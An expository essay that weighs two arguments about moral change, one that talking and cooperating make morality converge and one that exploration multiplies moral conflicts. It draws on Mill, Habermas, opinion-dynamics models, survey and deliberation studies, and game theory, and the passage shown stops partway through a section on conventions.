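# Do communication and cooperation make morality converge, or does learning make it more complex?

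## The two arguments and what they mean by convergence

Moral convergence is the process by which the moral views or norms of different people or societies become more alike over time. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and enforces by approval, blame or punishment. Two arguments disagree about whether to expect moral convergence. The convergence argument is that people who talk and cooperate with one another will come to share a morality centred on everyone's well-being. The complexity argument is that people keep finding new techniques, ideas and ways of living, which add moral conflicts faster than anyone settles them. Neither argument has a single author, but John Stuart Mill's short defence of individual freedom, *On Liberty* (1859), contains a good part of each.

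### The convergence argument

1. People gain from cooperation. Together they can produce, trade and defend things that none of them could manage alone.
2. Cooperation lasts only on terms that all the participants can accept, since those who reject the terms can withdraw, resist or cheat.
3. To find such terms people have to give one another reasons, and communication exposes bad ones: reasons that rest on factual error, or that appeal only to the person who offers them.
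4. The reasons that survive appeal to something in which every party has a stake, and the effect of a norm on each party's own life is the obvious candidate.
5. So, as cooperation and communication spread, accepted terms drift towards shared well-being, the standard that norms should serve the interests of everyone they affect.

The argument does not account for people who are affected by the terms of cooperation but did not accept them. Two firms that fix prices cooperate on terms that suit them both, while their customers pay more. The argument leads to shared well-being only if the people harmed by a norm have some way to refuse it.

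Cases offer some support for the premise about communication. In *Moral Dialogues*, Etzioni describes the disorganised and sometimes heated exchanges that citizens have every day about one another's moral positions. He argues that these exchanges can change people's positions and form "shared moral understandings" that then influence policy.

His examples are attitudes to environmental protection, same-sex marriage and smoking. Opinion moved on all three, so they show that moral discussion can end in agreement, but not how often it does.

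The premise also has a formal version. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online debate, follows Nielsen and Stewart in calling it the "optimistic thesis about learning", the claim that rational agents who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. Two theorems support it, both about Bayesian agents, who hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two such agents start without dogmatic beliefs and observe the same complete, infinite sequence of evidence, their probabilities for future events will converge. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those revised probabilities must be equal.

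Real people have neither endless shared evidence nor identical starting points. A more basic limit is that both theorems concern only the probability of events. Two neighbours may agree exactly on how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent and how many hours it would add to drivers' journeys, and still disagree about whether to lower it. The theorems don't imply that the neighbours will weigh lives against hours in the same way.

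In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) refuse to assume convergence. They write about how AI systems should handle moral disagreement, but the assumption they question is general. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents, under ideal conditions and with unlimited conversation, would arrive at a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry.

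In their own account, conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, and shared values are not required. Legislators from opposing parties can pass laws by following the rules of the chamber while disagreeing about nearly everything else. People comply with a law they dislike because they regard the procedure as legitimate, fear the state, benefit from complying, or obey out of habit. If that is right, cooperation may well require terms that everyone can accept, but leave people's moral beliefs as far apart as before.

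The comparison with geometry shows that one can reason coherently without the axiom, but not that the axiom is false. Leibo and colleagues treat the direction of humanity's long conversation as an empirical question, and they cite research on disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. They also grant that better information can settle some disputes, and that condemnation of certain extreme acts, such as war crimes, is widespread. They see this condemnation as a contingent product of history, though a defender of convergence would see it as an early result of convergence.

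### The complexity argument

Exploration means trying new techniques, ways of living, institutions or ideas whose moral consequences nobody yet knows. The complexity argument starts from it.

1. Learning and exploration keep opening new options.
2. Existing concepts and institutions do not fully cover the new options, so people develop new ones, with new norms attached.
3. Each new option or norm can conflict with norms already in force.
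4. Settling a conflict takes time, and often takes a further norm or exception, which can cause conflicts of its own.
5. Conflicts arise faster than people settle them.
6. So moral codes grow more complex, and the number of unsettled conflicts within them rises.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* fits the pattern. Doctors and families may believe both that nobody should deliberately shorten a human life and that nobody should tolerate unpreventable pain. They face a conflict when they must decide whether to withdraw life support from a dying patient. Both beliefs are much older than life-support machines, but nobody had to make that particular choice until hospitals had them.

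The first three premises are hard to deny. The conclusion depends on the fifth, which is a claim about rates, because a society that invents a great deal but settles its disputes quickly would end up with fewer open conflicts.

### Both arguments in Mill

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defends freedom of opinion in the second chapter, *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, and freedom in ways of living in the third. In the second chapter, he predicts that opinions will converge. As humanity improves, he writes, the number of doctrines that nobody disputes will constantly increase, and one could almost measure human well-being by the number and gravity of these undisputed truths. He thinks this narrowing of opinion is both inevitable and indispensable. But he also thinks that people who never have to defend a belief lose their sense of what it means,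 so he wants teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponent, as Socrates did by cross-examination.

A few pages later, however, Mill says that the most common case is for rival doctrines to share the truth between them. Even progress, in his view, mostly replaces one partial truth with another that better suits the needs of the time. He lists lasting oppositions (property and equality, co-operation and competition, liberty and discipline) and believes that few minds can balance them, so the balance has to come from a struggle between partisans. Questions about how to balance them may never be settled, however long people discuss them.

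In the third chapter, which is about conduct, Mill argues that as long as people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", with free scope for varieties of character short of injury to others. People differ in what makes them flourish, he says, just as they differ in the coats and boots that fit them. He credits Europe's progress to the many different paths that its nations and classes had taken. His evidence for this is thin. He contrasts Europe with China, which he describes as stationary for thousands of years, and few historians would now accept that description.

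Mill's experiments give the complexity argument only its starting point. He expects practice to show the worth of different modes of life and, over time, which uncustomary things are fit to become customs. Trial and selection would then contribute to convergence. He also limits the experiments to matters that do not primarily concern other people, whereas the complexity argument relies mostly on novelties that do.

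He did see convergence under way in his own time, and it alarmed him. Education brought people under common influences, better communications put people in distant places in contact, commerce spread the same ambitions through every class, and public opinion left nonconformists without protectors. None of these causes requires anyone to expose a bad reason. Communication and trade can make people alike through imitation and social pressure, so a fall in moral differences is not evidence for the convergence argument unless we also know why the differences fell.

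### What it is that converges

People's beliefs, norms and behaviour can each converge without the others. A population may obey a law against duelling while half of it still admires duellists. Mill's example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely professed that the poor are blessed and that they should give away all they have, but who looked to their neighbours to learn how far to act on these beliefs. Such people agreed closely with the early Christians in creed but very little in conduct. Treaties and statutes are therefore evidence mainly about norms, and surveys are evidence about professed beliefs.

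Convergence also differs from common direction, where societies' views move the same way, whether or not the gap between them shrinks. The invented figures below show the share of people in two societies who approve of a practice, at first and a generation later.

| Pattern | Society A | Society B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common direction, with convergence | 20% to 60% | 60% to 80% | 40 to 20 |
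| Common direction, gap unchanged | 20% to 40% | 60% to 80% | 40 to 40 |
| Common direction, with divergence | 20% to 30% | 60% to 90% | 40 to 60 |
| Convergence, opposite directions | 20% to 35% | 60% to 45% | 40 to 10 |

Reports of worldwide moral change often establish only that approval rose everywhere, which is true of three of the four rows. The measure can also mislead because approval cannot exceed 100%, so once the leading society nears that limit, any later rise elsewhere must narrow the gap. Mill wrote that the conformity he feared does not preclude change, "provided all change together", as when everyone dresses alike and the fashion changes twice a year. In that case, the gap stays small while the content keeps changing.

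Finally, people can agree and still be wrong. Mill calls the consolidation of opinion salutary when the opinions are true and dangerous when they are erroneous, and the process may look the same to the people involved. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about the world after the arrival of human-level AI, examines a demanding kind of convergence, which must be widespread and accurate and must also motivate people to promote the good, whatever the good turns out to be. Two people could fully share that motive and still disagree on every practical question. The essay rejects both present moral agreement and past moral progress as grounds for expecting such convergence.

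We can distinguish agreement from correctness without making the question of convergence depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. A realist can believe that most people will never find the moral truths, or will find them and not care. Someone who denies realism can still expect convergence, on the grounds that human beings have similar needs and face similar problems in living together. If convergence occurred, realism would be one possible explanation of it.

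### Consistent rules that conflict

Moral complexity is the number of moral concepts, norms and exceptions in use, and of the links between them. It differs from inconsistency, which the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defined exactly in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). As McConnell reports her definition in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), a set of rules is consistent if there is at least one possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been, in which people could obey every rule whatever circumstances arose there. To prove that a set of rules is consistent, one therefore need only describe one world in which the rules never conflict, even if they conflict in ours.

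Suppose Anna promises to help Ben move house on Saturday and to drive Carla to the airport on the day of her flight. The airline then moves the flight to Saturday morning, so Anna must break one of her promises. The rule that people should keep their promises is still consistent, because everyone could obey it in a world where Carla flies on Sunday and nobody else's promises conflict. The rules "always cover your head" and "never cover your head" are inconsistent, because nobody could obey both in any world. According to PhilArchive's summary, Marcus concludes that moral dilemmas are real and do not make a moral code inconsistent.

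McConnell accepts the logic but doubts that it comforts anyone. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's disclosures secret and a duty of candour to the court, which may require her to report the client's perjury. The duties are consistent because both could be met in a world without perjury, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath. The complexity argument depends only on conflicts like hers. In this wider sense, a set of norms or judgements is morally inconsistent if people cannot satisfy all of them in a situation that actually arises.

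People who hold the same moral theory can also come into conflict. In McConnell's example, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll for her birthday, and the only shop that sells it has one left. Both are act utilitarians, who believe that each person should do whatever will foreseeably have the best consequences for everyone affected. Neither knows about the other, and each rightly concludes that he or she ought to buy the doll, but only one of them can. They conflict even though they agree completely on a standard very close to shared well-being.

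A defender of convergence could reply that the example depends on ignorance. If Sally and Frank talked, the foreseeable consequences would change, and their shared theory might well pick out one buyer. But McConnell's broader point does not depend on ignorance. He argues that conflicts are bound to arise when many people deal with each other often and have a rich set of moral requirements. Only an implausibly simple theory could avoid them, such as one requiring nothing except silence and celibacy. He offers this as an appeal to common sense that shifts the burden of proof, and it is persuasive in that role.

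The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against using a fixed ranking of rules to resolve conflicts between them, because no such ranking is credible. Preventing harm sometimes matters more than keeping a promise, but it is far from clear that it always does. People tend instead to add exceptions, such as "keep your promises unless a life is at risk". Such an exception makes the moral code more complex but less inconsistent. Growth in the number of norms is therefore weak evidence that conflicts are accumulating, and some of the growth may come from people settling conflicts.

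### What each argument predicts

If the convergence argument is right, moral differences between societies should shrink as contact and cooperation between them grow. It isn't enough for societies to change in the same direction if the gap between them stays the same. Norms that rest on factual mistakes, or that burden people who have gained a voice, should disappear first, and the norms that replace them should serve more of the people they affect. Questions settled in this way should mostly stay settled. Convergence on a norm that harms a large group with full power to object would count against the argument, and so would lasting divergence between societies that trade and talk freely.

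If the complexity argument is right, moral disputes should cluster around new techniques, institutions and concepts. Societies that explore more should have longer moral codes with more exceptions, and communities that explore in different directions should come to disagree about things on which they once had no view. Above all, the number of unresolved conflicts should rise over time. If people settled conflicts at least as fast as new ones appeared for many years, that would refute the argument, even if moral codes kept getting longer.

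These predictions conflict less than the arguments seem to. Societies could move closer to agreement on slavery or the treatment of prisoners while new disputes arose over practices that did not exist a century earlier. To test the arguments against each other, one has to follow a single new question from its first appearance and see whether the views of the societies that face it end up closer together or further apart.

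## When talking brings moral views together and when it divides them

The convergence argument assumes that communication exposes bad reasons. But people can also come to agree without weighing reasons, as they do in the simplest mathematical model of agreement. The statistician Morris DeGroot published this model in 1974 to show how a committee could pool its members' estimates of an unknown quantity. Other researchers have since used it to describe how opinions of all kinds spread through a population.

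### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's model, each person's opinion is a number. Each person gives a fixed weight to everyone's opinion, including their own, and these weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with their weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before.

Take two people, A and B, and let the number stand for how acceptable they find some practice, from 0 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable). A gives a weight of 0.9 to her own opinion and 0.1 to B's. B gives 0.2 to A's opinion and 0.8 to his own. So:

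new A = 0.9A + 0.1B

new B = 0.2A + 0.8B

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a new gap of 0.7(B − A), so each round of talk shrinks their disagreement to 70% of its previous size. If A starts at 0 and B at 1, they move as follows.

| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.660 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.562 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.352 | 0.028 |

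A and B both end at 1/3. The weighted average (2/3)A + (1/3)B starts at 1/3, and the two equations leave it unchanged from one round to the next. Once A and B are equal, this average equals their common opinion, so that opinion must be 1/3.

The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 measure long-run influence. A has twice as much as B because B gives A's opinion twice the weight that A gives B's. If they swapped starting opinions, they would agree on 2/3 instead, even though nobody had offered a better argument. In this way, a group could agree on a cruel norm as easily as on a kind one. In larger groups, people have influence if they receive weight from others who are influential themselves. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model identifies this quantity as eigenvector centrality.

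One reply is that unequal weights may reflect differences in expertise. Taalaibekova explains that they can in a very similar model, which the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed as an account of rational consensus. This makes sense for weather forecasters, whose records anyone can check, but in a moral dispute the two sides often disagree about who the experts are. Averaging also improves factual estimates because independent errors tend to cancel out, as long as nobody has too much influence. But there can be errors only if there is a correct answer, and people who reject moral realism deny that moral questions have one.

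Agreement is almost automatic in DeGroot's model. People reach it whenever the weights they give one another's opinions stay fixed, everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, and everyone's opinion reaches everyone else, directly or through others. Explaining lasting disagreement requires changing at least one of these assumptions.

### Ignoring distant opinions

In 2002, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause changed the weights so that people average only opinions close to their own, according to a University of Washington lecture on peer disagreement. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and each ignores anyone more than 0.3 away. After one round, the first two agree on 0.125 and the other two on 0.875. The two pairs are now too far apart to influence each other, so their opinions stay the same however long they talk.

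If a fifth person joins at 0.5, she is within 0.3 of the people at 0.25 and 0.75. She draws them towards the middle, and they draw in the two at the extremes. After five rounds, all five agree on 0.5, so the presence of one moderate can determine whether a group ends up with one opinion or two.

Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues (2000) modelled meetings between random pairs instead of whole groups. When two people meet, each moves partway towards the other's opinion only if the two opinions are already close enough. The number of camps that remain depends mainly on how large a difference people will tolerate.

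In "The Dissemination of Culture" (1997), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled how culture spreads when similar people are more likely to interact. Each agent on a grid has a list of cultural features, such as language or religion, with one of several possible traits for each. Neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already match. When they do, one copies a trait from the other, which makes the two more alike. Yet the process often stops with several distinct cultures on the grid, because agents who become more like some neighbours can lose the traits they shared with others, and neighbours with no traits in common don't interact.

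Axelrod also found that more cultures survive when each feature has more possible traits, but fewer survive when there are more features. With more features, neighbours have more chances to share something. If that carries over to morality, exploration would tend to divide people when it produces new answers to old questions, but might give them more common ground when it raises new questions.

There is some evidence that moral opinions are especially likely to behave as these models assume. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review studies in which people who saw their view as a moral one conformed less to a group that disagreed with them and were less swayed by persuasive arguments. So more channels of communication may mostly help people find others who already agree with them, as printing did for the religious reformers of the sixteenth century.

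### What rational agents must agree on

People who average opinions don't try to infer others' evidence from them. Aumann's theorem, by contrast, assumes that people draw every correct inference from one another's opinions. Under that assumption, people who start with the same probabilities (a "common prior") cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event.

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that both coins show heads. Both coins do show heads, so each person's estimate is 1/2. When the first person announces hers, the second can infer that her coin shows heads, since with tails she would have said 0. He then announces a probability of 1, so she can infer that his coin shows heads too. They now agree, having shared only their probabilities.

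In the proof, E is the event, p and q are the two people's probabilities for it, and S is the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open.

1. In every part of S that the first person's private information could pick out, her probability for E is p. Otherwise p would not be common knowledge.
2. The average over all these parts is then also p, so the probability of E given S is p.
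3. By the same reasoning about the second person, the probability of E given S is q.
4. With a common prior, the probability of E given S is a single number, so p = q.

The last step fails if the two people started from different priors, because each would then have their own probability of E given S.

The theorem doesn't settle differences in values, like the one between the neighbours who disagree about the speed limit. A moral realist might still treat another person's values as evidence of a moral fact. One could then apply the theorem to the probability that a moral claim is true. But this works only if both people started with the same probabilities for moral claims, and people who disagree deeply about morality usually didn't.

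### Arguments that work on almost everyone

Unlike averaging and Aumann's theorem, a theory by the Swedish researchers Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues predicts which moral view would win. Their theory is close to the convergence argument. It uses the idea from psychology that moral arguments appeal to a few basic concerns. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to almost everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if people can justify it more easily than its opposite using the widely accepted kinds of argument.

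Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the model in equations. Let L be the share of liberals who hold the favoured opinion, C the share of conservatives who hold it, and P the share of the whole population. Let a, between 0 and 1, be the size of the argument advantage, and let r be the small chance that someone meets an argument in a given period and is open to being swayed by it. Then, with a little rearrangement:

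change in L = r[(1 − L)P − (1 − a)L(1 − P)]

change in C = r(P − C)

The first term for liberals counts those who adopt the favoured opinion, and the second counts those who abandon it. The advantage reduces only the second term. Conservatives respond equally to arguments on both sides, so they move towards the opinion they hear most often.

Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the favoured opinion, a is 0.5 and r is 0.1. In the first period, the share of liberals who hold the favoured opinion rises from 50% to 51.25%, while the share of conservatives stays at 50%. In the second, the conservative share rises by about 0.06 of a percentage point. In this model, the two groups move apart at first, but they converge if the process runs long enough, with everyone holding the favoured opinion.

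The result is different when neither side has an advantage (a = 0). Liberals and conservatives end up split in the same proportions, but the population as a whole stays as divided as it was. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, a summary for the general public, gives examples. Support for same-sex marriage rose fast because the case for it rested on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Many of the conflicts the complexity argument depends on are like euthanasia, with arguments about harm or liberty on both sides. The model also holds the arguments fixed, whereas according to the complexity argument, exploration keeps supplying new ones.

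Strimling and colleagues first tested the theory on a large scale in 2019, using 74 issues and 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. They found that opinions with an argument advantage became more popular among both liberals and conservatives, and that those with a larger advantage gained popularity faster.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) measures the advantage with surveys. People are given a list of general arguments and tick those that justify their own opinion and those that the other side would use. If 70% tick "someone is denied his or her rights" in support of an opinion and 10% tick it for the opposite opinion, the difference for that argument is 0.6. The advantage is the average of these differences over all the widely accepted arguments. It is much the same whether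 supporters or opponents do the ticking.

They then tested how well these scores would have predicted the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018 from data up to 2010. The root-mean-square error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending each opinion's past trend and 6.7 for assuming no change. For predictions from 2016, only two years ahead, the scores did no better than past trends. Researchers also measured the argument advantages well after 2010, and people might find it easier to think of fair-sounding reasons for opinions that are already winning. The team has since published forecasts up to 2030, which don't have this weakness, and has reported a similar pattern in surveys from 94 societies.

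Evidence about the mechanism is weaker. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuade conservatives. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on this had mixed results.

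Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) compared how often people discuss politics with their opinions on 81 issues in the General Social Survey and 27 in the American National Election Studies. Liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal opinions, while among conservatives the frequency of discussion made little difference. Liberals and conservatives who talk about politics often are therefore further apart than those who rarely do. This fits the model's early phase, in which liberals move first, but it could also be because committed liberals enjoy discussing politics.

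### How rarely adults change their minds

If arguments drive these trends, some people must be changing their minds and not changing them back. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for such people in the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of the same adults three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds and don't change back, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

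Kiley and Vaisey analysed 183 questions and found no sign of lasting change on about 40% of them. On most of the rest, fewer than 1% of people appeared to have made a lasting change. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had only been wavering, about 129 should have kept the new answer at the third interview. 147 did, so about 18 people seem to have changed their minds.

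Gay rights were the main exception among moral questions. Answers to all six questions about them showed lasting change, while leading politicians were changing their positions too. By contrast, opinion on legalising marijuana moved mostly because younger people with different views replaced older ones.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 20 percentage points in forty years. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels to argue that adults keep adapting their views after major changes in their lives.

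Still, the panel studies suggest that adults don't often argue one another into new moral positions. Arguments may have more influence on the young, who are forming their views for the first time. If so, the argument-advantage model could correctly predict the direction of change but be wrong about whose minds change. Convergence would then take generations and depend on which arguments young people hear.

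### What small groups do

Surveys can't show what happens in a conversation, but experiments can. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, used the audiences of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver. They analysed 3,288 people in the first and 582 in the second, all in groups of three. The Buenos Aires audience judged four cases:

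- an abortion in the twentieth week of pregnancy
- parents who smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family
- a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, using contraception
- researchers who delete an artificial intelligence that has asked them not to

People first privately rated, from 0 to 10, how acceptable each action was and how confident they were in their judgement. Each group then had up to two minutes to agree on a shared rating, and could record that it had failed to agree. In Buenos Aires, people then gave a second private rating.

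Opinions were far apart at the start, with 34% to 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the case. Even so, most groups in Buenos Aires reached agreement. The sample sizes in one of the paper's tests imply that about 73% of second ratings came from people whose group had agreed.

Groups agreed more often when the person in the middle was confident and those at the extremes were not. The middle person also had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and conclude that they act as mediators. These mediators play a similar role to the fifth person in the bounded-confidence example. However, the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so something else about these people may explain their influence.

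Discussion did change minds. People who had started at an extreme changed their private rating in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% in a separate group of 98 students who rated the cases twice without discussing them. But the audience's private views overall stayed about as far apart as before, even though thousands of people had just spent several minutes looking for agreement and had mostly succeeded. The standard deviation of private ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on abortion. It also rose slightly on the siblings and the artificial intelligence, and fell slightly on the baby.

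In such experiments, some people may agree with the group in public without changing their minds. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, gave people dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Participants judged the dilemmas alone, then in small groups, then alone again. Groups approved of breaking the rule more often than individuals did, but the discussion did not change individuals' own judgements. Participants also felt less stress after responding as a group, perhaps because they shared the responsibility.

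These groups judged more by the consequences for everyone, which looks like a move towards shared well-being. This would be stronger evidence for the convergence argument if members had kept judging that way on their own. If people simply find it less upsetting to approve of a harmful act when they are with others, a group might also approve of harm that benefits nobody else.

### Group polarisation

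The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further in that direction, an effect known as group polarisation. They hear more arguments for the side the group favours, they want the others to think well of them, and they grow more confident as others agree with them.

He tested this in Colorado in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. Residents of Boulder, a liberal city, discussed climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with one another, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs did the same. Discussion made most of the groups more extreme and brought their members into closer agreement. It also moved the liberal and conservative groups further apart.

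Shifts among the trios in Buenos Aires were more evenly divided. In 41.1% of their debates, the group's average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale, and in 42.5% it moved towards the middle. The moves towards the middle were larger on average, at 1.5 points compared with 1.1. Groups that reached agreement were less likely to become moderate if their ratings were lopsided, such as 0, 9 and 10, where the middle person is already near an extreme. Who takes part therefore matters at least as much as whether people talk.

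### Fair discussion and the agreement of everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his theory of morality, discourse ethics, on the idea of a fair discussion. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept its foreseeable consequences for each person's interests. The discussion must be open to anyone with something relevant to contribute, give everyone an equal chance to speak and to question others, and be free of threats and deception. Habermas thinks that under these conditions, people are swayed only by the better argument.

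He meant this as a standard for norms, not a forecast about actual conversations. No experiment can refute the claim that people would agree in an ideal discussion, especially not an experiment that allows two minutes per case. But the convergence argument depends on actual discussions moving towards such agreement as they become fairer, and the experiments do provide evidence on that.

Part of the evidence supports Habermas. The Colorado groups polarised when people with opposing views were absent, as one would expect if fair discussion requires everyone affected to be there. In Buenos Aires, people who disagreed strongly could often find common ground without pressure, since the organisers had told them that agreement brought no advantage. People may underestimate their ability to agree. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that pairs who talked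 face to face reached consensus more often than other participants predicted when they only imagined such conversations.

The way people agreed fits Habermas's theory less well. He distinguishes a compromise, which the parties may accept for different reasons, from a consensus, which they accept for the same reasons. Two people who settle on 5 because one wanted 0 and the other 10 have probably reached a compromise. Moderates brought others together partly through their confidence, which is not an argument. If people go along with a group's verdict but privately keep their old judgement, the better argument has not convinced them.

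One response is to give up consensus as the aim. In *The Dark Side of Morality*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that people polarise partly because they think of moral truths as things to discover. He proposes instead that people create moral truths by negotiating compromises, and he expects this to make them more willing to work across their differences. That would suit the trios in Buenos Aires, but it would also make moral agreement depend on bargaining, where people who have little to offer, or no way to walk out, usually get poor terms.

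## Which norms cooperation favours

People can keep cooperating without discussing morality, as long as each can stop when the other cheats. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when the threat of stopping works and which terms of cooperation it can sustain. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or to defect (take advantage of the other).

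| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If A and B meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. So both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

### The threat to stop cooperating

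Now suppose that they meet again and again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is high if people are patient and expect to go on meeting. Each of them plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for ever. If B follows this plan, A can choose between:

cooperating throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

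defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.5. Two entirely selfish people can therefore keep cooperating, without police or affection for each other, if the next round matters to them at least half as much as this one. This supports the convergence argument, but the same threat can also enforce much worse terms, which weakens it.

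### Unequal terms that last

Suppose that A and B alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 per round, and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 each per round.

B can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, but the arrangement gives him 1.5, so he tolerates it if he is patient enough. He needs more patience than equal terms would require. He is most tempted to defect in the rounds of mutual cooperation, when he could get 5 at once, and he resists only if δ is at least about 0.84.

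This is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. It applies when the players are patient enough and can see what the others do. For any average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of play, there is an equilibrium with those payoffs, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves if everyone else turned against them. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Equal cooperation is one such equilibrium, and so are countless unequal arrangements.

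The second premise of the convergence argument was that cooperation lasts only on terms that all participants can accept. B accepts his terms only in the sense that he prefers them to no cooperation. The worse his alternative, the worse the terms he will accept, and a party that can use violence can make that alternative very bad, as slaveholders did.

Equal terms need less patience and produce more in total (6 per round compared with 5.5), which is an argument for convergence, but A would have to give up a quarter of her income to move to them. The folk theorem also shows only which arrangements can last. To predict which ones people will reach, we need to know how norms spread and how groups enforce them.

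### Punishment and useless norms

In a large group, refusing to cooperate with one cheat often means refusing to cooperate with everybody, so groups usually punish the cheat instead. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, modelled people who follow a norm, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish.

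In a hypothetical village, every adult must undergo a painful ceremony that leaves them 2 points worse off and benefits nobody. The others punish anyone who refuses by taking 5 points. Villagers lose 1 point if they help punish a refuser, but those who stand by are punished in the same way as refusers. Each villager does better by undergoing the ceremony than by refusing, and by punishing than by standing by. Once everyone complies, nobody loses points by punishing. The villagers might all want the ceremony to end, but none of them gains by being the first to skip it.

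The calculation would be the same if the norm required people to keep a shared well clean, so punishment makes a norm stable whether or not it does any good. But the model relies on people punishing those who fail to punish, and researchers disagree about how much costly punishment of this kind occurs outside the laboratory.

Boyd and Richerson have also suggested how useful norms might eventually replace others. When groups have different norms, those with better ones may grow or attract migrants, and their neighbours may copy them. This would gradually eliminate pointless ceremonies. But the process favours any norm that helps a group succeed, so a norm that helps a group conquer its neighbours can spread as easily as one that keeps its wells clean.

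### Conventions within and between groups

People sometimes follow a norm just because everyone else does. Drivers don't need to be threatened to keep to the side of the road that oncoming traffic expects. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young modelled people who remember some of what others did recently, usually choose the best response to it, and occasionally make a mistake or try something else. In the model, nearly everyone in a population follows the same convention most of the time, but separate populations can settle on different ones.

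Young and Mary Burke later found this pattern among farmers in Illinois who rent land for a share of the crop. In the north of the state, landlord and tenant usually took half each, while in the south the tenant usually took three-fifths or two-thirds. Soil quality varied widely from farm to farm within each region, but the shares hardly varied. Neighbouring farmers, who had plenty of contact with one another, converged on local custom.

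The model also gives the convergence argument some support, because fair conventions can be harder to upset. Suppose that landlords and tenants each demand a share of 100. They get what they demand if the two demands add up to no more than 100, and nothing otherwise. Compare two conventions:

- Under a 75–25 split in favour of landlords, if more than a third of tenants start holding out for 50, a landlord who demands 75 can expect less than 50. Landlords then do better to settle for half.
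- Under a 50–50 split, more than half of the landlords would have to start demanding 75 before tenants did better to settle for 25.

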